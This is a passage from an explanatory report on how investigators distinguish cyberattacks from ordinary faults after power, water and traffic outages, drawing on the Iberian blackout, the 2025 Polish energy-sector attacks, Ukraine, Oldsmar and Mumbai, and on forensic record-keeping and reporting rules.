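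An explanation can rule out an attack in this way only if it goes back to the initiating event. If it begins with a power converter becoming unstable, investigators still have to explain why. The committee's account of the Spanish blackout is strong on the final chain reaction but weaker on the first oscillation, and some of the disconnected generators had no fault recordings.

Any attack that caused the Spanish blackout would have to fit into those gaps and leave no trace in the records the cybersecurity group examined. That is possible, but no published evidence points to it, and ordinary equipment faults could fill the same gaps. The search and the physical explanation are more convincing together than either alone, because different people produced them, mostly from different kinds of data.

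### The European experts and the question of an attack

Neither ENTSO-E's announcement of the final report (ENTSO-E, 2026) nor the panel's simplified diagram of root causes includes a cyber cause. When the panel published its first report in October 2025, ENTSO-E board chair Damian Cortinas said that nothing in the findings had indicated a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2025).

These statements should not count as a second search for intruders. European law gave the panel the job of conducting a technical investigation. ENTSO-E lists panel members from grid operators, regional coordination centres and energy regulators, but none from a cybersecurity agency. Cortinas's remark carries some weight because voltage and power measurements might have revealed a failure that made no physical sense, but those measurements would not show an unexplained login.

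The panel also depended on companies for its data. Modern Power Systems reported that Portuguese and French organisations had supplied data on time, while several Spanish distributors and generating companies had not supplied good-quality data. Some Spanish data was still missing when the panel wrote its first report. Relying on the companies that run the plants thus weakened both inquiries. The panel helped rule out an attack mainly by giving a more detailed physical explanation of the blackout than the committee did.

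### Ruling out an attack within days

Operators often rule out an attack long before any inquiry reports its findings. On 9 August 2019, a power failure in Britain affected more than 800,000 customers. A director of National Grid said the company was certain that neither malicious action nor a cyberattack had caused it, while the energy regulator was still demanding an urgent investigation. Joe Weiss, a control system security consultant, objected three days later in Control Global's *We can’t detect a cyber attack that trips a plant* (2019).

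Weiss argued that it was premature to rule out an attack before anyone knew the cause. Companies had few ways to check control systems for traces of an attack after a failure, and substation engineers were not trained in cybersecurity. Weiss cited malware that had stayed in an American utility's OT networks for more than seven months, until an engineer could not communicate with some substation equipment. Malware at a petrochemical plant went undetected even after it had shut the plant down. If companies can miss intrusions for that long, a quick check in the first few days after a blackout cannot establish with certainty that there was no attack.

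Some of Weiss's other points are weaker. Weiss found it suspicious that a large wind farm and a gas-turbine plant had stopped at almost the same time, but plants can do this without a common command, as the Spanish plants did when they disconnected within about a second of each other. Weiss also mentioned a database of 1,170 cyber incidents in control systems. It seems to use a broad definition, since one of Weiss's examples of an unrecognised incident is a set of frozen power-flow measurements that nearly caused a European blackout, and measurements can freeze without an attacker.

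The best reply to Weiss starts from a premise Weiss accepts, that the vast majority of outages have mechanical, human or environmental causes. If one large outage in a thousand were an attack, an operator who announced "this was not an attack" after every large outage would be right 999 times out of 1,000 without investigating. National Grid therefore had good reason to think an attack unlikely.

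For the same reason, outsiders should give such announcements little weight. The operator in the example would say the same thing after the one real attack, so the announcement adds nothing to the base rate. It would be more useful for an operator to say what it had checked, for example that relays at both plants had recorded an electrical disturbance and that staff had not yet examined the control computers. The public would then know that an ordinary cause was likely, and investigators would know what was left to check.

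On the evening of the Iberian blackout, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, told a press conference that the causes were not yet known, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. His statement was more cautious and less reassuring than National Grid's, but it was accurate and left investigators free to follow the evidence.

People can also be too quick to blame an attack. Weiss described a July 2019 war game at the US Naval War College in which the organisers presented utility staff with hypothetical malware in their OT networks. The staff immediately accepted a cyber cause and acted hastily.

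## How have real attacks been recognised, and when were faults mistaken for attacks?

Outside war games, people have mistaken attacks for faults and faults for attacks. In December 2025, staff at a Polish heat and power plant mistook a cyberattack for a contractor's error. In 2011, officials in Illinois wrongly blamed Russian hackers for a broken water pump. Investigators corrected both mistakes by checking whether the suspected cause had reached the equipment that failed.

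### Thirty sites that lost contact but kept generating

On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland lost contact with local grid operators. The same day, someone tried to destroy data at a manufacturing company and at a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, described the evidence a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

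The farms kept producing electricity because the damage was to their remote terminal units, which pass readings and commands between a substation and a distant control room. Operators could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the breakers received no command to open. CERT Polska judged that the attacker had enough access to interrupt generation too, though losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

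The failure in Poland looked quite different from an ordinary cascade like Spain's, in which plants disconnected because of the voltage. In Poland, the generators were fine and the communications failed. A common-cause failure was a more plausible alternative to an attack, since a bad software update can disable the same type of device at many sites at once.

Several findings count against a faulty update as the cause. Most of the farms used one make of controller, and on these CERT Polska found corrupted firmware (a device's built-in software) labelled with a version number that none of the affected sites used. A bad update could also carry an unfamiliar number, but it would not explain why a second manufacturer's controllers failed the same day by losing their system files. Both manufacturers independently confirmed that the damage was an attack. Logs recovered from the second make also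 showed login attempts on 25 December at every site that used it.

### What tied the attacks to one actor

Each farm had a perimeter device that served as its firewall and remote-access gateway. The device's logs would normally show where an intruder had connected from. The attacker had reset these devices, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them.

The agency nevertheless concluded from "technical analysis" that one actor was behind all the attacks. It did not set out its reasons in one place, but its report describes several overlaps. The strongest is a wiper, a program that destroys data. The copy on an operator's computer at one of the farms differed from the first version used at the large heat and power plant only in one line of identifying text. According to their time stamps, both were built in the same second on 26 December. CERT Polska found no other public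 copies with that identifying text, so two unrelated attackers are unlikely to have had the program.

The attacks also shared servers. CERT Polska lists one IP address used against several organisations in December, both to log in and to run the wiper, and another used against several in November. Records like these can connect victims even when the perimeter devices hold no useful evidence.

The evidence that a single actor carried out all the attacks is weakest for the manufacturing company. The online summary of CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) says that the wiper there was identical to the one at the plant, but the full report describes a different program written in a different language. The remaining links are the date, a similar way of spreading the program through the company's network, and possibly the shared servers, though the report does not say which organisations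 each server was used to attack. The case is strong for the plant and the farm where the wiper was found, and fairly strong for the other farms, which suffered similar damage on the same day.

CERT Polska was more cautious about earlier activity in the large plant's network. Someone had explored the network between March and July 2025, and someone was in it again late in the year. The agency thought one actor was probably responsible for both intrusions but said it could not fully confirm this.

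The large plant also provided good evidence that somebody was directing the attack as it happened. Security software stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines where it had already started running. Two modified versions followed that afternoon, which would not have happened with a software fault. Their build times were less than an hour apart. CERT Polska warned that build times are not reliable on their own, but these matched the rest of the chronology.

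### The plant that blamed its contractor

A second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, also stopped that morning. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the plant's steam turbine and a water-treatment system shut down. The operators restarted them quickly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

| Date and time | Event |
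|---|---|
| 18 to 25 December 2025 | An intruder explores the plant's network |
| 29 December, about 5:30 | The intruder becomes active again |
| About 7:00 | The turbine and water treatment stop |
| About 7:30 | Staff begin restoring equipment |
| About 10:10 | The intruder's activity in the plant ends |
| 30 January 2026 | CERT Polska publishes its first report, without this plant |
| 8 August 2026 | CERT Polska publishes its findings on this plant |

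Maintenance was under way at the time, and the plant's staff assumed that the contractor's engineers had made an error. This was sensible, because mistakes during maintenance are much more common than cyberattacks. The plant's staff reported the stoppage to CERT Polska for information only, but CERT Polska opened an investigation because it knew what else had happened that day.

Timing alone could not have established sabotage. Suppose Poland has 50 such plants and a contractor accidentally stops each one once every two years (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one accidental stoppage on any given day would be about 7%, which is low enough to justify a closer look but too high to conclude that a stoppage was sabotage.

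The staff said that the controllers had been stopped and locked with a password. An engineer might stop a controller by mistake but would be unlikely to lock it as well.

Investigators took more than three months to find out how the intruder got in. They used network logs to trace the intrusion to a controller with a built-in mobile modem, from which the intruder had reached the rest of the plant. That controller was damaged, and a laboratory could recover nothing from it. Staff had restored the other controllers from backups, which shortened the outage but deleted the logs on those controllers.

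CERT Polska therefore worked backwards from the effects, testing one hypothesis at a time. It first considered whether the controller had accidentally been left open to the internet, and ruled this out by checking which devices of that type had been visible on Polish internet addresses. It then learned that the controller used a private mobile network run by the local grid company. The mobile operator had logs of that network, the plant had its own traffic records, and a router at one of the attacked wind farms had login records. Investigators matched the times in these records and traced the intruder from the wind farm across the mobile network to the plant. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack that had used such a route.

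The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* says that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because a router log survived. CERT Polska's account relies at least as heavily on logs from the mobile operator, which was not a target. Some details remain unknown. The traffic records show the intruder connecting to the controllers, but the account of what happened to the controllers comes from staff statements.

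If this plant had been the only target, its stoppage would probably still be recorded as a contractor's mistake. The number of known attacks is therefore a minimum, and base rates calculated from it may be too low. Nobody knows by how much, because operators seldom investigate brief stoppages with an obvious explanation. CERT Polska now asks companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

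Official statements also played down the effects. In January, the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) mentioned attacks on two heat and power plants and said there had been no negative consequences. If this plant was the second of them, the statement left out a stopped turbine.

### Which Russian service?

Investigators agreed that the evidence pointed to Russia but disagreed about which group was responsible. According to the Associated Press' *Poland faced a surge in cyberattacks in 2025*, the candidates were Sandworm, which the US government has attributed to Russian military intelligence (GRU), and Dragonfly, which the FBI associates with Center 16 of the Federal Security Service (FSB).

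The security company ESET, whose software had blocked the wiper, attributed it to Sandworm with medium confidence. ESET compared the wiper with one used in Ukraine that it attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. Both skipped certain folders and treated large files differently from small ones. The scripts that launched them also did similar jobs, though their code was not very similar. ESET added that Sandworm often attacks energy companies, and that ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the European Union. As evidence against the attribution, ESET noted that Sandworm had usually hidden its purpose when operating in Poland.

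Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, a group that overlaps with Sandworm. Dragos, an industrial security company, had worked on the response to the attack, but its public summary does not give the evidence for this attribution.

CERT Polska looked mainly at the hijacked servers and routers the attacker had connected through. In records of internet traffic, it found more hijacked devices with almost identical characteristics, and the communication between them largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had published about Dragonfly. CERT Polska also compared the wiper with Sandworm's earlier tools and found them too dissimilar to support an attribution. It left the wiper used against the manufacturer out of the comparison, partly because it suspected that AI had written most of its code. It could not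 determine whether Sandworm had taken any part.

ESET and CERT Polska could both be right, because ESET attributed only the destruction of data to Sandworm and suggested that another group might have broken in first and handed over the access, as had happened in Ukraine in 2025. But CERT Polska found that the destructive stage also used Dragonfly's infrastructure, including for the connections used to deploy the wiper. If there was a handover, Sandworm must therefore have used Dragonfly's servers.

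CERT Polska has the better evidence, because the servers used in the attack point to the attacker more directly than a resemblance between programs does. ESET's argument that no other group was known to do this is also weak, because a group could have been doing it for the first time, and CERT Polska says this was the first destructive activity publicly attributed to Dragonfly. CERT Polska's conclusion still depends on linking the servers to Dragonfly and Dragonfly to the FSB.

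On 13 July 2026, Britain and the European Union formally blamed the FSB's Center 16 for the attack on Poland's grid. Neither the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* nor the European Union's *Cyber / Russia* includes technical evidence. The governments may have had secret intelligence, but outsiders cannot treat their statements as a further check on CERT Polska's findings. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* notes that the Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out such attacks.

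The British statement also says that the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. CERT Polska gives almost the same number for the large plant's heating customers, so the British figure may be for heat rather than electricity.

ESET's Anton Cherepanov told the Associated Press, "Whether it's these Russians or those Russians is a detail." An engineer restoring a wind farm's controllers doesn't need to know which Russians were responsible, but a government deciding whom to punish does.

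### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

Utilities in western Ukraine had much clearer signs on 23 December 2015. Breakers opened at more than 50 substations belonging to three companies, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a study for a US programme on industrial security. Operators saw their cursors move and open breakers while they tried to regain control, as Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* recounts. By the next day the utilities suspected a cyberattack and were asking for help from two American specialists, Lee and Conway, who later wrote *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*.

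Outside experts were sceptical at first. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, an information-sharing body for the power industry, and SANS, a security training institute, explains that companies with reliability problems often find malware on their networks and wrongly blame it. The SANS team changed its mind on the combined evidence of malware samples, interviews with operators who had been present, and confirmation from several companies and the US government.

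Malware was present in Ukraine too, but SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* argued that it could not have caused the outage by itself, although many people assumed it had. One of the programs erased files on the SCADA computers, but a distribution grid that loses its SCADA keeps supplying power until something opens a breaker. SANS inferred that a person had operated the breakers through the utilities' own control systems, and that the file-erasing program was used to delay repairs. The operators' accounts supported this.

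When investigators find malware alongside an outage, they can ask whether the malware was able to change the state of the equipment. If it was not, they need to look for another cause, whether hostile or not.

American officials reached their conclusion mostly through interviews. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* says that a US team spoke to staff at six organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence. The staff agreed that the attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of one another and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Interviews were more persuasive here than in the North American inquiry of 2003 because the Ukrainian staff had watched the attack happen and several groups of witnesses gave the same account.

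E-ISAC and SANS rated the attack as confirmed and scored its credibility 5 out of 5, even though investigators did not know every step of it. The technical information scored 4 out of 5 because nobody had recordings of network traffic during the attack or logs from the field equipment.

The outage of 17 December 2016 was smaller and had fewer witnesses. A transmission substation near Kyiv lost power, cutting electricity to part of the city for about an hour. The main evidence was a program that ESET and Dragos analysed publicly in June 2017. It could send commands to breakers using substation communication protocols, and ESET found that it contained an activation date matching the day of the outage. ESET had not investigated the substation, so it described the program's role as highly probable rather than certain.

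Cardenas' team at UC Santa Cruz (2024) later obtained malware samples from two attacks on Ukraine and ran them in a simulated control room and substation network. The tests showed how the programs interact with grid equipment, but investigators still need records from the day of an outage to determine what a program did.

### Illinois, 2011: a login from Russia

In November 2011, a pump failed at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A computer repairman checked the SCADA logs and found a login from a Russian internet address five months earlier. The Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center reported that hackers had broken in and burned out the pump by switching the system on and off. Joe Weiss, a consultant, made the report public.

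The username beside the Russian IP address belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He was on holiday in Russia in June when the water district phoned to ask for help, and he logged in to look at some data. Kim Zetter, who reconstructed the episode for *Wired*, found that nobody at the intelligence centre had phoned him before issuing the report.

The Russian address misled officials because it was real and looked foreign, and they did not ask why a login in June would break a pump in November. Mimlitz's explanation accounted for the login, and a separate examination of the logs pointed to an electrical or mechanical fault in the pump. Investigators needed both findings, because an innocent login did not explain why the pump had failed. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

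### Oldsmar, 2021: a cursor that moved

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water-treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported seeing the cursor move on its own and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, more than a hundredfold. The operator restored the setting at once, and nobody was harmed. The county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, told a press conference that someone had broken in remotely.

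A cursor moving by itself had been a real sign of attack in Ukraine. In Oldsmar, however, there was one witness, one changed setting and no physical damage. Staff also used remote-access software legitimately, so a colleague could have been moving the cursor.

In 2023, Al Braithwaite, who was city manager during the incident, said that the FBI had found no outside intrusion and that the same employee had probably changed the setting by mistake. The FBI said only that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Operator error is now the more likely explanation, but the public evidence for it is thin. It consists of an official's recollection and an unsuccessful search for an intruder, and the FBI has not published the logs it examined. The sheriff's account had spread around the world two years before the correction, and people still cite Oldsmar as an attack on a water supply.

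### Mumbai, 2020: malware and a blackout

Mumbai lost power for hours on 12 October 2020, which stopped trains and forced hospitals onto backup generators. In February 2021, the security company Recorded Future reported that a group linked to China had targeted organisations in India's power sector. The *New York Times* connected this targeting to the blackout, although Recorded Future had said the connection was unsubstantiated.

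Officials then gave conflicting explanations for the outage. Anil Deshmukh, the home minister of Maharashtra state, said a police cyber unit had found signs of possible sabotage, including 14 malicious programs and the transfer of about eight gigabytes of data from unknown foreign servers. The next day the national power minister, R. K. Singh, blamed human error. He said two teams had investigated, and one had found cyberattacks but no connection between them and the failure in Mumbai.

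The malware and the timing made sabotage plausible, but Deshmukh's account did not explain how the programs could have disconnected a power line. Engineers who examined the line failures corrected the sabotage explanation. Singh had an interest in avoiding a public accusation against China during a border dispute, so his word alone should not settle the matter. Human error is still the better-supported explanation because it accounts for the outage, whereas the malware is evidence only that someone may have been inside the computers.

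## What records survive an outage, and who holds them?

The smaller Polish plant had lost the logs on its own controllers, but CERT Polska could trace the intruder there because a mobile phone company and a wind farm still had logs from that day. Most investigations have to gather evidence from several organizations like this. Grid companies, power plants, telephone companies and equipment suppliers each keep records for their own purposes, and some last only a few days.

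### What each kind of record can show

| Record | Typical detail | What it can show | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault recorder | About 1,000 or more samples a second, for a second or so around a fault | The shape of the voltage and current waves at one place | Grid companies and large power plants |
| Synchronised phasor measurements | 25 to 60 readings a second | How voltage and frequency moved across a region | Transmission operators |
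| Relay and sequence-of-events records | 1 millisecond | Which protection operated and when each breaker opened | The owner of the substation or plant |
| SCADA history | A reading every few seconds | Commands, alarms and what operators could see | Control centres |
| Login and network logs | 1 second or finer | Which accounts and devices were connected | Utilities' IT departments, suppliers and telephone companies |

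Fault recorders and phasor measurement units measure the grid's physical behavior. Most fault recorders save data only when something triggers them, such as a jump in current, so they can miss a slow change. Phasor measurement units run continuously and timestamp each reading by satellite, so engineers can compare distant substations at the same instant.

Suppose a breaker opens at 3:12 a.m. The fault recorder shows normal voltage and current beforehand, which argues against a short circuit. The relay's record shows that the breaker opened on a remote command, and the SCADA history shows which workstation sent it. The login log shows that a contractor's account was connected to that workstation. Investigators now know which account to ask about, but not which person or program was using it. If an AI agent was using the account, they would also want the logs held by the AI provider.

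Computers do not record everything that matters. *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)*, a NIST guide (Salfati and Pease, 2022), gives the example of rising pressure in a pipe, which could mean that malware changed a value in a controller or that an operator closed a valve by hand. The guide therefore advises control rooms to keep a logbook of maintenance, shift changes and operators' decisions. It also suggests recording the operators' screens continuously, so that investigators can see what the staff saw.

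To show that someone altered a setting, investigators also need a record of what it was before. The guide recommends storing approved copies of controllers' programs in a separate, secure place. Investigators can then compare a hash of each program (a short code calculated from a file's contents) with the hash of the approved copy. If the hashes differ, the program has changed, though an engineer may have changed it for a good reason and forgotten to store the new version.

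A full capture of network traffic preserves the messages themselves, including commands to equipment, but needs more storage than many organisations can afford. A flow summary takes less space but records only which devices communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. It could show that an unfamiliar computer contacted a pump controller at 3:11, but not whether the computer sent a stop command.

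### How one second can reverse cause and effect

Investigators can combine these records only if they know how far apart their clocks are. In this invented example, a relay at substation A responds to a short circuit by opening its breaker. An automatic scheme at the control centre then orders breaker B to open, to prevent an overload elsewhere. The substations' clocks are right, but the control centre's is one second slow.

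| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Relay opens breaker A | 14:05:10.2 | 14:05:10.2 |
| Control centre orders breaker B to open | 14:05:10.8 | 14:05:09.8 |
| Breaker B opens | 14:05:11.0 | 14:05:11.0 |

If the logs place a protective command 0.4 seconds before the first failure, when it was actually a response to that failure, the command looks like the cause of the outage. An investigator might then look for whoever sent it.

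The logs show breaker B opening 1.2 seconds after the command. If this breaker normally opens after 0.2 seconds, the control centre's clock was probably a second slow. But the command could also have taken an extra second to arrive, so investigators should check the clock against other events that day before correcting the times.

According to ENTSO-E, two of the large losses in the Iberian cascade came about a second apart, at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17. If a plant's clock was off by a second, its log could show the plant tripping before the earlier loss when it actually tripped after.

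Salfati and Pease recommend setting clocks by satellite or another authoritative source before any incident, and allowing for delays in the network that distributes the time. North American rules require the clocks on certain grid recorders to be within two milliseconds of the correct time. Two clocks that meet this requirement differ by at most four milliseconds, so investigators can trust the order of any two events recorded more than four milliseconds apart.

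### How evidence disappears while engineers restore service

Many industrial devices keep their logs only in working memory. According to Salfati and Pease, new entries eventually overwrite old ones, and restarting the device or cutting its power erases the log. A blackout can therefore destroy evidence without anyone intending it. Substation relays usually have batteries, so their electrical records of a blackout often survive better than records on computers without backup power. After the Iberian blackout, S&P Global also reported that Red Eléctrica had yet to publish full data for 28 and 29 April because measuring equipment had failed when the power went out.

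Repairs can erase more records. A technician who restarts a frozen workstation clears its memory, and one who reinstalls its software may overwrite the hard drive as well. Both are sensible ways to get a plant running again, since there is usually no attacker to investigate. Salfati and Pease describe a standing conflict between managers, who want the system back as soon as possible, and investigators, who want time to study it.

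Their main solution is to collect as much data as possible before anything goes wrong. If a device has been copying its logs to a central server all year, restarting it loses little data. For data that hasn't already been collected, they advise copying the most short-lived first, starting with memory and network traffic, then hard drives, and finally archives. The order can change if, for example, someone is about to wipe a hard drive.

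How long investigators can delay a repair depends on the service. Suppose a waterworks has stopped and copying its server's memory takes 40 minutes. The delay is acceptable if the town's water tower holds six hours' supply, but if it holds only half an hour's, engineers should restart the server and accept losing the memory's contents. If they have a spare controller, they may be able to restore service without losing evidence by installing the spare and keeping the suspect one powered but disconnected.

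Salfati and Pease accept that cleaning and restoring a system quickly is sometimes better than preserving it. Even then, staff can photograph the screens and the controllers' status lights in a few minutes. Salfati and Pease ask staff to record a hash of anything they collect, work only on copies, and keep a chain of custody, a list of everyone who handled the item, when and why. Without that list, a court or a rival expert cannot reliably check that the file in the laboratory is the one from the plant.

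Investigators also have to decide whether to study equipment on site or in a laboratory. A laboratory is safer and removes time pressure, but Salfati and Pease note that a controller's behaviour can be hard to understand away from the machinery it runs. In some cases they favour examining a running system, under safety supervision and with tools already tested elsewhere. Without these precautions, a careless search could cause a second outage.

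### Deciding whether a fault needs a cyber investigation

No utility could do all this every time a pump stops. Salfati and Pease observe that malfunctions are more common than attacks in operational technology, and the two usually begin with similar symptoms. A company will exhaust its investigators if it treats every fault as a possible attack, but it will miss the early stages of a real attack if it never does.

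The framework has six phases: routine operation, first identification, technical handling, cyber investigation and response, the end of the incident, and follow-up. Staff normally treat a problem as an ordinary fault at first. Maintenance and security staff each make a quick check, and they close the case only if both agree that it is a known malfunction. Otherwise, engineers inspect the equipment more deeply while security analysts watch the network. If they find no technical explanation, managers decide whether to declare a suspected cyber incident and call in the response team. Staff can skip steps when the signs are obvious, as when ransomware has locked the computers.

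Requiring both groups to agree is a good safeguard, because operators are keen to close a case and security analysts are keen to keep it open. But some of the suggested questions could mislead them, such as whether anyone has recently done maintenance on the system. Someone had at the smaller Polish plant, so the staff blamed the contractor. It would have been better to ask whether maintenance could explain why the controllers were locked with a password.

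The framework also lets managers end an incident before anyone has answered every question. A utility has to return to work at some point, but this makes the end of an incident weak evidence that the utility has found the cause.

The US Department of Energy's CyOTE programme covers the stage before a company decides what kind of problem it has. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cybersecurity for the Operational Technology Environment (CyOTE)* (2021) describes a method that begins with a triggering event, an anomaly that seems worth investigating. Staff then gather related information and look for further anomalies, or for signs that there are none. If they find enough evidence of malicious activity, they start an incident response. Otherwise, they treat the event as a maintenance problem.

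This default makes sense for a company with a pump to repair, because attacks are rare. It would be a bad rule for an official inquiry, which would reach the same conclusion whether it had ruled out an attack or just found little evidence. An inquiry can instead record the cause as undetermined.

CyOTE concentrates on three sources: alarm logs, the screens operators use to control equipment, and remote logins. The laboratory calculated that these could reveal 77 of the 89 techniques (about 87%) in a public catalogue of attacks on industrial systems. The share of attacks they would reveal could differ, because the calculation counts rare and common techniques equally. A company can use these sources only if it has kept the records.

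CyOTE's history also helps explain why owners matter so much to an investigation. The programme began in 2016 by trying to pass companies' data to outside analysts. Disputes over custody of the data slowed the work, partly because of uncertainty about grid security rules. When analysts received a large set of data, they found several anomalies, but months after the events, and they needed the company's help to interpret them. From 2019, CyOTE concentrated on helping companies investigate for themselves.

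Outside investigators need help from staff who know what is normal at the site, but those staff may have made the mistake that caused the outage, or may work for a company that faces a fine. Investigators can reduce this problem by copying the raw records before asking anyone to interpret them.

CyOTE has since produced tools to support these judgements. Idaho National Laboratory's *Operational Process for Trigger Identification and Comprehension (OPTIC)* describes an application that helps staff decide whether an anomaly might be malicious or is only a maintenance matter. The laboratory's website for the programme, *Cybersecurity for the Operational Technology Environment*, describes a statistical model that links observed events to possible attack techniques. The model's developers had only 27 documented incidents and filled the gaps with expert opinion, so its probabilities reflect organised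 judgement more than measured frequencies. An internal Idaho National Laboratory presentation says the whole method aims to understand the information a company has, "not get more data".

### What electricity companies must record and report

Power grids have the most detailed record-keeping requirements of the three services. The NERC dates below are for the United States, since Canadian provinces adopt the standards separately.

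| Rule | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| NERC PRC-002 | July 2016, with all equipment due by July 2022 | Record faults, breaker openings and grid behaviour at selected sites |
| NERC PRC-028 | April 2025, phased in until 2030 | Do similar recording at large solar, wind and battery plants |
| NERC CIP-007 | July 2016 | Log logins, failed logins and detected malicious code on the more important systems, and keep the logs for 90 days where feasible |
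| NERC CIP-008 | January 2021 for the one-hour reporting rule | Report a cyber incident that compromises or disrupts an important grid system within one hour of identifying it as such |
| EU Regulation 2016/631 | April 2019 for most duties | Fit fault recorders at new power plants above a size that each country sets |
| EU Regulation 2017/1485 | September 2017 | Classify and report grid incidents, and investigate the largest |
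| EU Regulation 2024/1366 | June 2024, with some duties phased in | Report certain cyberattacks on electricity companies within four hours |
| EU NIS2 Directive | October 2024, through national laws | Give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later |

PRC-002 is the closest thing to a standard for blackout evidence. Fault recorders must take at least 16 samples per cycle of the current, or 960 a second on a 60-hertz grid. Other recorders must store at least 30 readings a second of the grid's behavior. Owners must keep the data retrievable for ten days, so an investigator who requests it after that may be too late. When a regulator or grid coordinator asks for the data, owners have 30 days to hand it over.

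Login records last longer but may still not go back far enough. CIP-007 requires utilities to keep them for 90 days, and the intrusion in Ukraine lasted nine months. A newer standard, CIP-015, will require utilities to monitor traffic inside their most important control networks. Control centres have until October 2028 to comply, and other sites until 2030.

American utilities must also report major disturbances to the Department of Energy, whatever the cause. They have one hour to report a cyber event that interrupts the grid's operation, and six hours to report an outage that affects more than 50,000 customers for an hour or more. These reports alert officials quickly, but utilities write them before anyone has had time to investigate, so they are weak evidence of the cause.

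The same caution applies to NIS2, which requires companies to state in their 24-hour warning, where relevant, whether they suspect an unlawful or malicious act. A company in the Polish plant's position could honestly have answered no. NIS2 also binds companies only once their country has passed its own law. In May 2025, the European Commission formally warned 19 countries, including Spain, Portugal and Poland, that they had not fully done so.

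In Europe, a large blackout also triggers an investigation automatically. ENTSO-E set up its expert panel on the Iberian blackout because Regulation 2017/1485 requires one for a blackout at the top of the official scale. The blackout also triggered a second inquiry. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain* explains that a separate EU regulation requires regional coordination centres, which help neighbouring grid operators plan together, to investigate disturbances of that size. Neither inquiry can recover data that a plant never recorded.

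### Water utilities and traffic authorities

American water utilities must follow strict record-keeping rules, but these mostly cover water quality. They must keep the results of chemical tests for ten years and of bacterial tests for five. Many plants that treat river or lake water must also record the water's cloudiness at each filter every 15 minutes. These readings might show roughly when treatment went wrong, but they are much too far apart to show whether a power failure or a command to a pump came first.

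Water utilities have no federal equivalent of PRC-002 or CIP-007. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including electronic controls, every five years and to prepare an emergency plan. It does not require them to keep controller logs for any set period. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and two water associations challenged it in court.

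Traffic signals have no comparable federal rule either, though many modern signal controllers record the time of each light change and each passing vehicle to a tenth of a second. The federal highway agency encourages cities to use these data to improve signal timing, but cities decide whether to collect them and how long to keep them. An investigator might therefore find detailed records for one junction and none for the next.

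A 2022 US law, CIRCIA, would require companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and to preserve the related data. These duties start only when a rule from CISA takes effect, and in 2025 the government postponed that rule to May 2026.

The EU treats the three services more alike. NIS2 covers electricity, drinking water and waste water, and road authorities that control traffic, unless traffic management is a minor part of their work. Operators in all three services face the same reporting deadlines if they fall within the directive's size limits or a country has designated them. The directive does not set a common period for keeping logs, so investigators may still find better records for some outages than for others.

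When power, water and traffic signals fail together, this unevenness in the records can distort the findings. Investigators may be able to reconstruct the power failure to the millisecond while relying on staff memories for the pumps and signals. They will then find it easier to confirm or rule out an attack on the grid than one on the waterworks, and they should not treat the lack of waterworks records as evidence that nobody interfered there.

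### Why the European panel struggled to get Spain's data

Collecting data for the inquiry into the Iberian blackout took more than three months, even though the inquiry had a legal mandate, the support of governments and a list of the data it needed. The panel began work on 12 May 2025. By 28 May, ENTSO-E, the grid operators' association, was asking Spain's energy minister for help. Its letter, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), said Red Eléctrica had reported that third parties, mainly local distributors and generating companies, were reluctant to share data and cited duties of confidentiality. ENTSO-E promised to keep the data strictly confidential and use it only for the investigation.

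The letter also shows that the panel had limited power to obtain data. EU law required it to collect the data that the affected transmission operators reported, so it had asked Red Eléctrica to help obtain other companies' data. When that stalled, the panel had to ask the government for help. ENTSO-E said it would accept the data from Red Eléctrica, the Spanish government's own inquiry or the owners directly.

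The minister, Aagesen Muñoz (2025), replied on 24 June with the published, non-confidential version of the government's report and offered further clarification. The report could help the panel with the sequence of events but could not replace the plants' own recordings.

In June, the electricity industry's lobby group Eurelectric said that Red Eléctrica and ENTSO-E were not sharing their data, and objected that the panel had excluded associations of local distributors (Rinaldi, *Data access on Spanish blackout is lacking, electricity lobby group finds*, 2025). Spanish utilities also criticised the panel for including Red Eléctrica staff. ENTSO-E's board chair, Damian Cortinas, replied that the panel needed their expertise and that its 45 members came from across Europe (IENE, *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says*, 2025).

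An investigation of a grid needs the people who run it, but Red Eléctrica was publicly blaming the power plants. Even a generating company with nothing to hide might reasonably have hesitated to give its records to a group that included Red Eléctrica. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that it had answered the panel's requests on time and that the panel's first report acknowledged this.

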